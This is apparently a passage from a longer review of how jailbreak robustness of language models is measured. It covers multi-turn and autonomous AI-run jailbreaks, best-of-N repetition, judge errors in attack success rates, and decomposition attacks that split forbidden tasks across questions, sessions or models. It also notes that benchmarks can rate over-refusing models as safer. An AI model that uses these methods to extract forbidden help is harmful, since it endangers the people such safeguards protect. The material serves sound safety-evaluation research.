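A fairer test gives two attackers the same number of tries and lets only one of them see what happened before. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran such a test as part of the benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries*, which they presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios gives the defending model a job and something it must not do. In one, the model decides which papers a conference accepts. The attacker writes one author's response to the reviewers and tries to get the paper accepted even though its scores are too low.

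Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in a total of 945 contests. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and had access to its earlier attempts, the replies and the scores. Jain and colleagues then counted how many contests the attacker had won after different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
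| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. (The abstract on the ICML conference page gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, which Jain and colleagues later revised.) But the contrast with the first round is partly due to how the scenarios were developed. Jain and colleagues looked for scenarios in which attacks could succeed over several rounds, so immediate wins would be rare.

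The rise also doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. If each round were an independent try with Gemini's first-round failure rate, 15 rounds would produce a success in up to about 13% of contests, not far below the 16.8% observed. The equal-tries test is more convincing. It used three scenarios and gave every attacker 15 tries per contest. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none of 36. The numbers are small, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code in which the attacker had already fixed the fault, but even without those two the difference is too large to be chance. This is the best answer to the objection about Scale's testers, since it shows that reading the replies can help an attacker without extra tries.

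However, the defending model saw only the latest message in each round, so from its side this was not a conversation. When Jain and colleagues let it remember the earlier rounds, without changing the attackers' instructions, the attackers' wins fell from 31 to 17 of 54. A model that can see a series of failed attacks has more reason to be suspicious of the next one. An attacker who can open a new conversation after each refusal avoids that suspicion, so a test that keeps everything in one conversation could also underestimate the threat.

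The researchers also resent the messages from 62 successful contests to all three models. These attacks succeeded in 67% of trials on the model they had originally worked on, but in only 12% on the other two. A fixed list of attacks that worked on one model can therefore make another look safer than it is. This isn't true of every pair of models, since attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

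### The same first answer, different conversations

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested defenders that did remember the conversation. Each conversation began with one of 466 plain questions that patients might ask a medical chatbot, on topics such as harmful advice and misinformation. GPT-4o-mini then read the conversation and wrote three more messages to push for an unsafe answer. The same model judged the replies, and the table shows the share it rated unsafe at each turn.

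| Defender | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The difference at the first turn is within the margin of error, but by the fourth turn it is 19-fold. A benchmark that stopped after one reply would have missed it. Nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's decline came at the second turn, where about half of the attacker's messages only restated the request, so a test with one follow-up would have found most of the problem for this model.

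Much of the 19-fold ratio comes from Claude getting safer as the conversation went on. It openly described the attacker's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. So the single-prompt result overstated the other model's safety and, under this attacker, understated Claude's. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs et al., 2024) had drawn a similar conclusion from older models, where protection against single-prompt attacks did not guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or the reverse.

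The ratio exaggerates the practical difference, though. A patient who gets dangerous advice in the first reply still has it even if the model refuses the next three times. If we instead count conversations with at least one unsafe reply, Claude's rate is at least 31.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's is at most 100%, so GPT-4.1-mini's rate is at most about 3.1 times Claude's. The comparison is also with a plain question, so it doesn't show how either model would have handled a strong single-prompt jailbreak.

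Sheoran and Hao separated the effect of continued pressure from the effect of letting the attacker read the model's replies. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a fixed script of follow-up messages raised the unsafe rate to 58.6% by the fourth turn. The rate was 59.7% when the attacker could reword the messages but had to keep the same order of tactics, and 78.8% when the attacker could also choose the tactics. A benchmark that replays fixed conversations would therefore catch some, but not all, of the failures that single prompts miss.

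The choice of attacker also affects the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacked another copy of itself, 49.4% of the second replies were unsafe, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker. The later turns are unusable because Claude increasingly refused to write the attacks, and the test program passed those refusals to the defender as if they were the patient's messages, which made the defender look safer. A conversational test can overstate safety as much as a list of old prompts can if the attacker is weak or refuses to write attacks.

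Other researchers have found that safety gets worse as conversations continue. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on medical ethics in Japanese, and the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. Models specialised for medicine did worst. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-prompt attacks with the same harmful aims when each gets one try.

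### Attackers without special skills

Scale's study also left open the possibility that multi-turn jailbreaks need experienced testers, which might make them too rare and expensive to matter much. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested this in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*, by having AI models run the whole attack. They gave each of four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, a harmful goal and general instructions on persuasion. The attacking model then held a ten-turn conversation with one of nine target models, without further human help.

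The widely quoted success rate of 97.14% means that on 68 of 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm rating. For a single target, the rate ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61.43%. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked the targets directly for the same things, no model gave a reply with the highest rating on more than about 4% of the goals. This control shows that the targets would not have answered anyway, but it doesn't show that the conversation was necessary, because the researchers did not have the attackers write single-prompt jailbreaks.

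The attackers also differed widely in how often they succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 got the highest rating on 90% of the goals against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%, often failing because it revealed its strategy to the target. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, almost never succeeded as an attacker. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are out of date, but attackers can use newer models too.

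These results weaken the objection about scarce experts but do not remove it. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work, and the researchers refined their longer instructions, which they have not published, through extensive testing. Someone with skill still has to write similar instructions, but other people can then reuse them easily. Knowledge of the subject may remain a greater obstacle. Scale's testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to get answers in that field within 30 minutes. Hagendorff and colleagues could check the accuracy of only some of the replies that their attackers obtained.

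## The case that reported success rates cannot be compared

Both the case for single prompts and the case for conversations rely on comparing success rates. In Scale AI's study, for example, six automated attacks together got past the defence LAT on 10.0% of goals, while human testers did so on 75.4%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper from a Microsoft team, argues that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. An early version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), made the stronger claim that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper instead sets out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

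### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the researchers counted survivors after two years in the first group and after three years in the second, the percentages would measure different things and would not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients enrolled. Doctors also use such percentages to estimate how future patients will do, just as an attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of how often an attack would succeed on goals beyond those in the test.

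To specify what an ASR estimates, they define a threat model with three parts, $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The success criteria $s$ are a rule that would correctly classify any reply as a success or a failure. The distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ describes which forbidden requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows and is allowed to do. For the publisher's chatbot, $s$ might require the reply to name the right murderer, $\mathcal{D}$ might be questions from readers who want to know the ending, and $\mathcal{C}$ might allow one message and no access to the model's internals.

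A tester cannot use $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$ directly, so the judge stands in for $s$ and the benchmark's prompts stand in for $\mathcal{D}$. Two ASRs are comparable if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and if the judge and prompts measure those quantities accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. The usual margin of error does not show whether either condition holds.

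### One try or 392

Coherence often fails because two tests allow different numbers of tries. Suppose one try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, so it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If two testers use the same attack on the same model with $p = 0.01$, the one who makes one try per goal should expect an ASR of 1%. The one who makes 392 tries per goal, and counts the goal as reached if any of them works, should expect 98%, because $0.99^{392}$ is about 0.02.

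The number 392 comes from a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. For each request, they drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, used one model to select the most promising of the 392, and had a second model judge it. They reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, one of the automated attacks in Scale AI's study. But GCG's score was based on only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also judge replies to 392 of the 500 intermediate prompts that GCG produces.

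That would equalize the number of replies but not the amount of computation, since GCG needs a lot of it to find each prompt. Testers should choose which of the two to equalize based on what limits the attacker. An online service can restrict the number of messages, while someone who has downloaded a model is limited mainly by computing power. Testers have to specify this choice in the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ before anyone can say which attack is better.

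The formula also applies to one goal at a time, so an average success rate is not enough to predict the effect of more tries. For example, two models could each have an ASR of 20% on a single try. The first always complies on one fifth of the goals and never on the rest, so its ASR stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. The second has a 20% chance of complying on each try for every goal, so its ASR after 50 tries is practically 100%.

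Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 replies per prompt at each setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-try ASR stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is). The ASR over 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. As temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to work on a single try, but others went from almost no chance of working to a small one. A prompt with a 5% chance of working on each try has about a 92% chance of working at least once in 49 tries. Most of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from repetition combined with more random replies.

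If repeating a plain request works that well, an elaborate jailbreak should have to work better. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per goal but sending the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, compared with 0.31 for the plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the 0.88 and 0.83 are not strictly comparable either, and they set the temperature to 2.0, twice the maximum in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

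Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, and none succeeded when they sampled one reply per request. When they sampled 100, every request succeeded according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, and half did according to a language model that followed StrongREJECT's stricter instructions. Some replies were incoherent or irrelevant, which explains part of the gap between the judges. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures illustrate a methodological problem but don't show how often repetition would work on a current model.

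The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4.1-mini with ADV-LLM, the trained single-prompt attacker, and with a crude method that randomly changes letters and capitals. ADV-LLM was ahead after one try, but the crude method overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the crude method had succeeded on 92.6% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

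The same researchers show that testers can sometimes convert a score from one attempt budget to another. The obvious way is to measure each goal's success rate over 100 tries and put it into the formula. This missed the true result for 1,000 tries by 12 percentage points on average. A goal with no successes in 100 tries gets $p = 0$, although a true $p$ of 0.2% would produce a success in 1,000 tries about 86% of the time. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the spread of $p$ across goals. For large $N$, this gives

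$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - cN^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of tries and the data determine $c$ and $b$. The average error fell to 1.7 points. However, the method needs the number of successes for each goal, and a paper that reports a single percentage doesn't provide it.

### Judges that make different mistakes

Two tests with the same prompts and the same number of tries can still mislead if the judge is better at reading one model's replies than the other's. Let $a$ be the true success probability, meaning the share of replies that meet the criteria $s$. The judge flags some fraction of these, its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some fraction of the remaining replies, its false positive rate (FPR). The ASR it produces is on average

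$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

The first term counts the real successes that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, both with $a = 0.5$ and scored by the same judge. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected ASR is $0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46$. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected ASR is $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% on both systems.

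Published results suggest that a judge's errors can vary by model. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the two models' safety ranking.

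Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured the errors of four automated judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. One was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, and the others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge caught and the ASR it would have reported for the whole set, calculated from Gao's figures.

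| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | (reference) | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% |

Random noise alone doesn't explain the judges' low scores. When Gao put one sentence of refusal in front of a harmful reply and left the rest unchanged, the three general-purpose models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. These judges would rate a model that habitually apologizes before complying as safer than one that simply complies. Larger models would probably make better judges, and Gao did not try to improve the instructions.

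A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true value:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Both systems in the example then come out at 0.5, the correct value. However, the judge's errors differ between models and attacks, so the tester needs people to label a sample of replies for each model and each attack. For judges that flag too much, Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people agree are harmful. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. In the example, it would give 0.38 and 0.45, so the equally safe systems would still appear to differ.

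False alarms also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 harmless replies 98% of the time. An attack that tries each request 392 times would therefore get an ASR of 98% against a model that never gave a harmful reply. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in practice in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They tested Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. It had the highest ASR of the attacks they compared on one small model, Gemma 3 1B, but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's precision.

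Schwinn and colleagues also report that four common judges did little better than chance when compared with 6,642 human labels. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the set left out the ordinary refusals that judges handle easily. The result shows that judges are poor at telling real successes from false alarms among suspicious replies, which is a serious failing but a narrower one than being unreliable on all replies.

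*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that widely used judges define a successful jailbreak differently, so two judges can disagree without either being wrong. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are rare in safety training, such as Zulu, and had the replies translated back. The refusal-phrase program counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, and the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. These replies contained no refusal, so the program was right to count them as successes under its own definition.

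### Prompts that break no rule

Prompts that ask for nothing forbidden can also inflate success rates. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Sent once and without any jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time depending on the model, and 80% or more in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that the prompts themselves were a simpler explanation for these high rates than very unsafe models. Some of those about adult content asked for things like tips on using dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

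They then compared all ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied when Chu and colleagues ran the study. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material but named no campaign, so a model might reasonably reply by asking for details. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks worked more than 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

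Harmless prompts raise some models' scores more than others, which favours models that refuse too much. Suppose 40 of the 200 "hostile" questions for the publisher's chatbot are really about how detective novels work. A chatbot that answers these 40 but never reveals the murderer's name gets an ASR of 20%. One that refuses to discuss books at all gets 0% and looks safer.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related weakness, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts across categories. In the MLCommons results, models gave unsafe replies to plain requests about sexual content far more often than to plain requests about violent crime. The models' safeguards may be weaker for sexual content, or the prompts about it may be harder to answer safely.

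Benchmarks rank models most differently in categories where people dispute what counts as harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average was only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, but two tests that share a category name may not measure the same thing.

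### Single prompts and conversations alike

None of these problems depends on how many messages an attack takes. A single-prompt benchmark with one try per goal has an advantage in coherence, because every model faces the same prompts under the same conditions. Its scores can still be invalid if the judge grades some models' replies more accurately than others' or if the prompts are harmless. Multi-turn tests face the same problems with judges and prompts, and testers must also decide how many turns, rewordings and restarts to allow, each of which gives the attack another chance to succeed.

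Hagendorff and colleagues reported a success rate of 97.14%, counting a goal as achieved if any of 36 pairs of attacker and target succeeded. If every pair had an independent 10% chance on each goal, the formula for repeated tries would give 97.7%. The real pairs differed widely and were not independent, so this calculation doesn't explain their result, but it shows how high such a count can go when most individual attacks fail.

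Scale AI's comparison lacks coherence too, because the human testers and the programs had such different attempt budgets. On its own, the testers' 75.4% success rate against LAT is still a reasonable and useful estimate of how often a small team of skilled people could break it with half an hour each per goal.

### What imperfect rates can still show

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt one use of red teaming, or deliberate attacks by testers, from their critique. A successful attack can serve as an "existence proof" that a weakness exists. Scale's testers did break LAT, even if the comparison with automated attacks is flawed. The best argument for single-prompt benchmarks, that a confirmed failure on one message is a real failure, holds for the same reason.

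A single successful attack proves that a model can be broken, but not how often. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the critique of attack success rate (ASR) comparisons but rejects the conclusion that benchmarks are close to worthless, and calculates what their results can establish. In a test of 520 prompts, a result of no failures is about 14 times as likely if the model's true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. Even exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, since a 1% rate should produce about five. A test with one failure therefore proves that the model can be broken and also suggests that this is fairly rare.

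The evidence is much weaker when failures are rare. A test of 520 prompts without a failure is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that for the rarest and most dangerous kinds of misuse, no affordable list of prompts could establish which rate is correct. The rates also apply only to the attacks in the test, as scored by its judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the broader point that finding no risks in red teaming doesn't mean the risks are low.

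Kaur also explains why a high ASR can be uninformative. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models can't help a tester tell them apart. The tester needs the difference between the two rates, which a success rate for only one model doesn't show.

A large difference in ASR can show which of two models is less safe even when the judge is mediocre. Suppose a tester knows only that the judge catches at least 70% of real successes and wrongly flags at most 20% of the other replies, and that its errors may differ between models within those limits. By the equation for $a$, a model with an ASR of 5% has a true rate of at most about 7%, and a model with an ASR of 70% has a true rate of at least 62.5%. Leaving aside sampling error, the second model must be less safe on these prompts. With ASRs of 46% and 60%, the true rate could be as high as 66% for the first model and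 as low as 50% for the second, so either could be less safe.

In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, Google's Gemma 2 ranked among the three safest of 13 models under every combination of prompts and scoring method they ranked. Two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. These rankings left out one scoring method that flagged nearly everything. In the middle of the table, a model tuned for finance moved nine places depending on the prompts and the scoring. A benchmark can thus identify a model with almost no safeguards, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two average ones.

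Rankings of attacks can also be more stable than their success rates. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge flagged it ten times in a row. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the order of the three attacks they ranked stayed the same. Their test used only ten prompts and fairly small models, and it did not vary the attacks' budgets, the change that reversed the ranking in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

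Many of these problems would be easier to resolve if researchers published more than one number. Chouldechova and colleagues ask them to define success and the attack conditions in advance, check that complying with each prompt would really be harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, add that researchers should report results for many settings of an adjustable attack, since the best setting alone doesn't show how typical its success is. Readers often can't tell how many tries an ASR includes. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many papers defined the measure ambiguously and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation.

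## The case that testing one conversation is not enough

A decomposition attack can succeed without producing any reply that a judge would count as forbidden. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot who had a key to the study, which guests had left the house by ten, and who in the family is left-handed. These are ordinary questions about the plot, and the chatbot answers them. If only one of the five suspects fits all the answers, the reader knows who did it, although the chatbot never named the murderer.

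If an attacker asks each question in a separate conversation, a multi-turn test misses the attack too. Some researchers therefore argue that tests should measure how much more an attacker can do with the model's help than without it, rather than score refusals by message or by conversation.

### Two models that each pass the test

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, describe how an attacker can do harm by combining models that a tester could judge safe when examining each separately. The most capable models available at the time refused harmful requests, while weaker open-weight models often complied but did difficult work badly. Many forbidden tasks combine hard but harmless work with easy but harmful work, so an attacker can give the hard part to a capable model and the harmful part to a weaker one.

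Jones and colleagues formally define an attacker who has a set of models and a limited number of turns. At each turn, the attacker reviews everything collected so far, then chooses a model and a prompt. The attacker wins if any model's reply has the forbidden property. Ordinary jailbreak testing is the special case with only one model in the set. They also had to limit the attacker's own ability, since someone who can do the whole task alone would win without help. They mostly studied automated attacks, in which a person fixes the strategy in advance and models do the rest.

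One of their tests set 300 tasks, each asking for a computer program that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged whether each program met both conditions. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2.0% of the tasks, or 3.3% when it split them up and did every part itself. Together, the two models succeeded on 42.7%. The 3.3% result is a control, showing that splitting the tasks achieved little without the stronger model.

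This pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded on 24.3% of the tasks alone and 49.7% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. A Claude model had also written the tasks, and no security expert checked the results. Still, the gains for the Llama and Mistral models are too large for a few grading errors to explain. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm without writing anything harmful. They want developers to test models in combination and to keep doing so after release, since another company's new model could create a new risk.

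### How much a permitted answer gives away

If no reply is forbidden, the tester needs something else to measure. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the attacker learns. They distinguish a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to know something and doesn't care whether the model ever states it. Let $q$ be the forbidden question, $a^*$ its correct answer, and $h$ everything the attacker has collected from the model. The "impermissible information leakage" is

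$$\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}$$

The fraction divides the attacker's confidence in the correct answer after the attack by their confidence before it. If the attacker began with five equally likely suspects and is now 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is $0.9 \times \log(0.9/0.2)$, or about 1.35. The factor in front of the logarithm gives little weight to changes that leave the attacker's confidence low. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% and going from 10% to 90% both multiply confidence by nine, but the first scores a hundred times lower.

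Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry from WMDP, a widely used benchmark. They kept the questions that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe and used the same guard model to filter the target model's inputs and outputs. A small attacking model either split the question or used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that rewrites its prompt after each failure. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting leaked 0.95 on average in biology, and PAIR leaked 0.43. Going from an even guess among four options to certainty would score about 1.39. Splitting did better in all four comparisons, though one of the differences, in chemistry, could easily be due to chance.

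Splitting also triggered the filter less often. In those biology tests, Llama Guard flagged an average of 0.34 messages per splitting attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack, out of about six exchanges. But the comparison put PAIR at a disadvantage, because PAIR had to get an answer to a question that the filter had been chosen to block.

A provider could try to limit leakage directly. In one scheme that Glukhov and colleagues analyse, the model gives its real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns nothing. If one answer could leak at most $L$ and the provider will tolerate $\epsilon$, then $t = \epsilon / L$. With $L = 1.35$ and $\epsilon = 0.135$, the publisher's chatbot would answer one plot question in ten. A reader who opens ten conversations could still collect up to ten times the tolerated amount, even if the answers are independent, as the simplest version of the proof requires.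 To keep the total across those conversations at 0.135, the chatbot would have to answer only one question in a hundred, and this limit would apply equally to honest readers.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off. Any defence that limits leakage also limits what honest users can learn, and users whose interests overlap with the attacker's lose the most. They compare the problem to privacy research. Organisations once published personal records with the names removed, until researchers identified people by combining the remaining details. The eventual solution, differential privacy, adds noise to limit how much any set of answers can reveal about one person, but this makes the answers less accurate. To calculate such a limit for a language model, the provider would also have to consider every combination of questions and everything an attacker might already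 believe, so the theory is more useful for showing that the trade-off exists than for setting $t$ in a real product.

### Questions hard enough to need the model

WMDP had a weakness as a test of misuse, since Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, 2025). An attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer anyway, and Brown and colleagues found that splitting such questions lowered accuracy. They also report that later models did not refuse the example tasks from Jones and colleagues' study. Many tasks in ordinary jailbreak benchmarks have a different problem. They are so easy that a weak model without safeguards can do them, so an attacker gains little by jailbreaking a strong model.

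Brown and colleagues therefore defined misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. A forbidden answer gives no uplift if the attacker's own weak model could have supplied it. To make $\Delta$ measurable, their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) contains only questions that weak models usually get wrong, that a strong model with safety training refuses, and that capable models without such refusals can answer. Very few questions meet all three conditions, and they kept only 50 biology questions from several thousand candidates written by GPT-4.1. They counted an answer as correct if three capable models agreed on it, so a mistake shared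 by all three could have gone undetected.

They then gave each attack up to twelve calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the share of the biology questions answered correctly. The jailbreak column gives the best of four methods, three that use a single prompt and one, Crescendo, that uses multiple turns. The last column shows the results after Brown and colleagues used only harmless examples to train the small attacking model to split questions better.

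| Model under attack | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

With 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Decomposition outperformed jailbreaks by a wide margin on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best, and by a moderate margin on o3. Brown and colleagues say that decomposition helps most against the safest models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused direct requests almost as consistently as GPT-5, and jailbreaks still worked on it about as often as decomposition did. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore seems to predict decomposition's advantage better than refusal of direct requests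 does.

The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% also overstates what GPT-5 contributed. The questions are multiple choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores lower than someone who guesses. When the small attacking model, Qwen2.5-7B, split the questions and answered all the parts itself, it got roughly 30% right, so GPT-5 added about 20 points. GPT-5's refusal training blocked many of the parts, but the 48.3% it answered were enough to produce that gain.

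### Whether stronger models make it worse

Liao and colleagues, whose robot example introduced cross-session decomposition, asked whether the danger grows as models improve. Let $R$ be the probability that an attacker who combines a model's answers to $k$ permitted questions ends up with something forbidden. Let $R^*$ be the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. The excess loss $\Delta$ measures how much worse the real model predicts answers than the ideal one would, and it normally shrinks as models get larger. (This $\Delta$ is unrelated to Brown and colleagues' uplift.) Liao and colleagues prove that

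$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}$$

The proof has three steps. First, a small excess loss means that the real and ideal models answer a single question similarly. Second, over $k$ independent answers, these differences add up. Third, combining the answers cannot make the two models easier to tell apart, so the risk from the real model must stay close to the risk from the ideal one.

Suppose $R^*$ is 0.6 and the attacker asks five questions. With an excess loss of 0.02, $R$ and $R^*$ differ by at most 0.22, so $R$ is at least 0.38. If a better model cuts the excess loss to 0.005, $R$ must be at least 0.49. But if the training data does not contain the ingredients for the forbidden result, $R^*$ is close to zero, and $R$ gets closer to zero as the model improves. The proof therefore applies when the dangerous knowledge is already scattered through the training data, and it does not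 establish that larger models are always more dangerous.

The bound is also too loose to estimate risk in practice. The excess loss is summed over the whole answer, so it accumulates with every token. An excess of 0.01 per token over a 100-token answer gives $\Delta = 1$, and for five questions the bound becomes 1.58. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.58 rules nothing out. Refusal training adds to the difficulty because it is meant to make the model answer differently from its training data.

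Liao and colleagues tested the mechanism by breaking 100 ordinary how-to instructions into separate facts and training models on text that contained the facts but not the instructions. Wider models assigned a higher probability to the complete instructions, which they had never seen. This is good evidence that a model can put scattered facts together, although the models tested were very small, with only three layers.

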